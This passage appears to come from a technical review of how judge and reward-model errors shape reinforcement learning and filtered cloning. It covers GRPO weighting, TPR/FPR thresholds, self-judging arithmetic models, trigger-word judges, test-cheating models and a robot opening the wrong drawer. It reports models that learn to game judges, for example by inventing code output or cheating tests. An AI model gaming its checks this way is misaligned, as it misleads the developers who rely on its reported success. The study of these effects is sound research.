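A filter that checks only the outcome can also miss faults in how the agent worked. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained agents to fine-tune other language models. Agents trained on episodes selected by outcome alone completed a successful training run in 10 of 12 settings, while those trained on episodes selected by behavior, or by both outcome and behavior, did so in all 12.

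## Reinforcement learning with judges that reward failures

When reinforcement learning uses a judge's verdicts as rewards, false successes can also mislead the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of judge errors in reinforcement learning for language models. Only some of the results apply to success-filtered cloning, because the two methods use verdicts differently.

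### What rejected attempts do

Unlike filtered cloning, reinforcement learning can push a policy away from rejected attempts, as in the robot runs described earlier. GRPO, a common method for language models, does this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of them, the weights are

$$w_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}, \qquad w_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

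A false success has the most influence when it is the only attempt the judge accepts. If the judge accepts one of eight failures, that failure gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the judge accepts all eight, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a model trained with filtered cloning would imitate all eight.

Reinforcement learning also updates the policy much more often. A cloning loop usually runs for a few rounds, but a reinforcement learning run can make hundreds of small updates, each based on new attempts by the latest policy, so a failure that the judge slightly favors has many more chances to become more common.

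Both methods favor behavior that the judge accepts more often than average, so the same types of failure should tend to spread under both. How fast they spread and how much harm comes from rejecting a real success are less likely to be the same.

### Difference and ratio

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when GRPO improves a model despite the judge's errors. They assume that the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability TPR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. The share of wrong answers, $p$, changes over training time $t$ as

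$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards.

If the judge rewards correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones (TPR > FPR), the model eventually stops giving wrong answers, however many errors the judge makes. The errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If the two rates are equal, the model doesn't improve, and if FPR is higher, wrong answers become dominant.

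To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs and randomly flipped some of the programs' test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
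| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

Learning reversed at the point the theory predicted. The runs were too short to show whether a model trained with a noisy judge would eventually catch up with one trained with a perfect judge.

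Filtering has the same threshold, because it raises the odds of success only if TPR/FPR is greater than 1. Above the threshold, the difference (TPR − FPR) and the ratio (TPR/FPR) can rank judges in opposite orders. The lenient judge A has the larger difference (0.75 against 0.52), while the strict judge B has the larger ratio (19 against 4.75).

This doesn't mean that judge A is always better for reinforcement learning, because $\sigma$ depends on the judge too. Dividing the equation by its version for a perfect judge gives the relative speed of learning:

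$$\text{relative speed} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{a(1-a)}}$$

Here $s$ is the current success rate and $a$ is the share of all attempts that the judge accepts. The result is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes. For judges A and B it gives these speeds, as a share of a perfect judge's:

| Current success rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
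| 5% | 38% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 68% | 31% |

So a strict judge suits a weak policy here too, and a lenient one suits a strong policy.

The formula also helps explain why the two judges with a difference of 0.3 had different results. At a success rate of 12.8%, it predicts that learning is 52% as fast with the judge that has no false positives as with the perfect judge, and 23% as fast with the judge that has no false negatives. The actual gains were about 40% and 23% of the perfect judge's. Rad and colleagues say the gap between the two judges supports their long-run convergence rates, but those rates favor the judge with no false negatives, which did worse.

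The formula is still only a rough guide. It predicts 52% for the judge with a difference of 0.7 as well, but that judge achieved about 73% of the full gain. It also doesn't explain the low-recall robot run described earlier, where the difference was about 0.6 but the policy didn't improve.

### Correcting one kind of error at a time

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from false positives and false negatives separately. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems and used it as its own judge. The model answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. During training, the researchers used the true answers to correct some of these rewards.

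| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped about as much as correcting every false negative, but the judge makes more false positives than false negatives. When the most common answer to a problem is right, the judge makes no errors on that problem. When it is wrong, every copy of it is a false positive and every correct answer is a false negative. The correct answer can't appear more often than the most common one, so there are at least as many false positives as false negatives.

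The corrections also change which problems the model learns from. When all false positives are corrected, no answer earns a reward on problems where the most common answer is wrong, so every weight is zero and the model in effect skips those problems. Skipping them seems to have done little harm, since a model trained with entirely correct rewards reached 93.2% in a separate comparison. When all false negatives are corrected instead, both the correct answers and every copy of the most common wrong answer earn a reward on these problems.

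In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting from correct rewards, introducing a fixed amount of error and varying only the mix of false positives and false negatives. Final accuracy rose as the errors shifted toward false negatives. They explain that a false negative weakens the push toward correct answers, while a false positive pushes the model toward a wrong one.

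They also found that errors tied to the model's own answers did more harm than the same amount of unrelated error. Guan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shuffled their judge's verdicts.

Self-judging also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Its average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. With correct rewards, that share rose to 95.5%. On many problems, the self-judging model had probably settled on a wrong answer that it used to give only some of the time.

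### Errors that the policy can reproduce anywhere

Egashira and colleagues designed judges whose errors followed a pattern. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, choosing problems on which training with a correct judge would raise accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

One judge accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from, and their accuracy leveled off below the level reached with a correct judge.

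The researchers then halved the accepted range, so that the judge accepted wrong answers only above the right one, or only below it. This lowered the initial FPR, but the trained models did worse, especially the larger one, OLMo3-7B. This is probably because the errors no longer cancel out, as with the one-sided errors in the robot picking experiment. If the right answer is 100, a judge that accepts anything from 100 to 110 trains the model to overestimate.

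Another judge accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct judge.

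To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues tried many three-token phrases as triggers. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

| | In better answers | In worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | accuracy levels off too low | accuracy collapses |
| Rare phrase | phrase can spread, and accuracy levels off too low | phrase fades, with little harm |

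Part of the collapse comes from negative weights. Once most attempts use the trigger and earn a reward, an honest attempt with a small mistake gets a negative weight, which pushes the model away from honest arithmetic. Filtered cloning doesn't have this effect, so a similar trigger might damage the model more slowly.

False negatives that followed a pattern were much less harmful. When a judge rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words, which confused the language detector. Both models started slowly but then improved at arithmetic.

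The finding that rare triggers are harmless agrees with a theoretical result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that wrong rewards for an output have almost no effect over a given training time if the policy is unlikely enough to produce that output at the start. The paper also shows that some errors can help. A model that is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones can get stuck on the partly correct ones, and a judge that wrongly gives those a low reward can speed up learning. This would be a reason not to give a robot partial credit for holding a cube above the tray if it often does so.

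### Errors tied to one problem

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found little harm from naturally occurring false positives. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the judge. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run, and registered the main analysis in advance.

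On 292 other problems, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better than those trained without them (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). This rules out a large loss from leaving out the tests, but training improved the models by only about two points on average, so a loss at the top of the interval would be about a third of that gain.

The original tests rewarded many incorrect programs. In an exploratory audit, Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong (95% interval about 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

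However, false positives didn't become more common during training. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no increase either, though the test on one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

The two studies differ in whether the same error earns rewards across problems. Putting "python" in an answer earned a reward on every problem, while a wrong program that passes three weak tests is usually useless on the next problem. Correct and wrong programs that pass the tests for the same problem also have equal weights, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that training preserved old errors rather than teaching new ones.

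Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction across the studies they review. False positives that a model can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first, while those it can't trigger do limited or gradual harm. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A judge of robot attempts that can't detect the gap under a cube probably makes the more harmful kind of error, because the robot can learn to trigger it by stopping at the same height in every scene.

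Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with more false positives in this check tended to have more during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 problems would remove about half of the false positives.

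### Opening the wrong drawer

Robots can also learn a failure that their reward model scores almost as highly as success. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead, a wrong-object failure, in 14.1%.

Two learned reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, scored each episode from camera images. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's true measure of task completion. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training, with 95% intervals.

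| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| True task completion | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 (10.0 to 18.2) | +1.9 (−1.8 to 5.6) |

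Training raised the success rate in every row. But with Robometer, it also raised the number of times the robot opened the wrong drawer per success, from 0.82 to about 0.91. With the true reward, that number fell to about 0.50. A developer who tracked only the success rate would miss this difference.

The effect also appeared on a real arm, in 120 trials per reward. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion and 8.3% for the starting policy. Success rates were 17.5% with Robometer, 20.0% with true completion and 10.8% for the starting policy.

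Robometer looked accurate before training because most failures were easy to recognize. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong object.

The judge's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes. Luo and colleagues show why such scores make both successes and wrong-object failures more common. Suppose training maximizes the average of the score $r$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy multiplies each episode's probability under the starting policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average.

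In filtered cloning, a failure type's share grows under the same condition. If the reward is yes or no, a failure type's average score is the rate at which the judge accepts it. The main finding of *CriticHack* should therefore apply to a cloning loop, at least in the first round.

The ratio of wrong-object failures to successes in later rounds depends on how often the judge accepts each. The success test in Robometer's published recipe stops an episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this test, but only 73% of successes did. In the ideal cloning model, a filter with those rates would multiply the ratio by 1.22 in every round.

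The condition depends only on the starting policy's episodes, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict the result of training beforehand. They labeled 120 to 512 episodes by outcome, scored them with the reward model and compared the average scores for each outcome, whereas one training run used 5,040 episodes. Their predictions were right in all nine settings they studied, although they made two of the predictions after training.

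A failure's score should be compared with the score of the behavior it replaces. In a cube-stacking task, the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced a successful stack. The outcome depended on whether wrong-cube stacks scored higher than successes. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of episodes in the one arrangement where they scored higher, and eliminated them in the other two.

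The re-rendered reward in the last row of the table fixes the problem without labels. After each episode, the simulator moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. The upper drawer then looks untouched, so opening it no longer looks like progress. The method needs a simulator for training, but three policies trained this way also did well on the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

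### False successes in fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning of language models is closer to success-filtered cloning than any of these experiments. Feng and colleagues varied the FPR in that setting in their matrix experiment, but only for one round.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained six models to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the tests. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the imitation stage also learned to cheat, but their real performance only leveled off.

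With so few models, this doesn't show that imitation made cheating more likely. The models that learned to cheat from the examples no longer cheated when the examples were filtered by their true outcomes instead of by whether they passed the tests.
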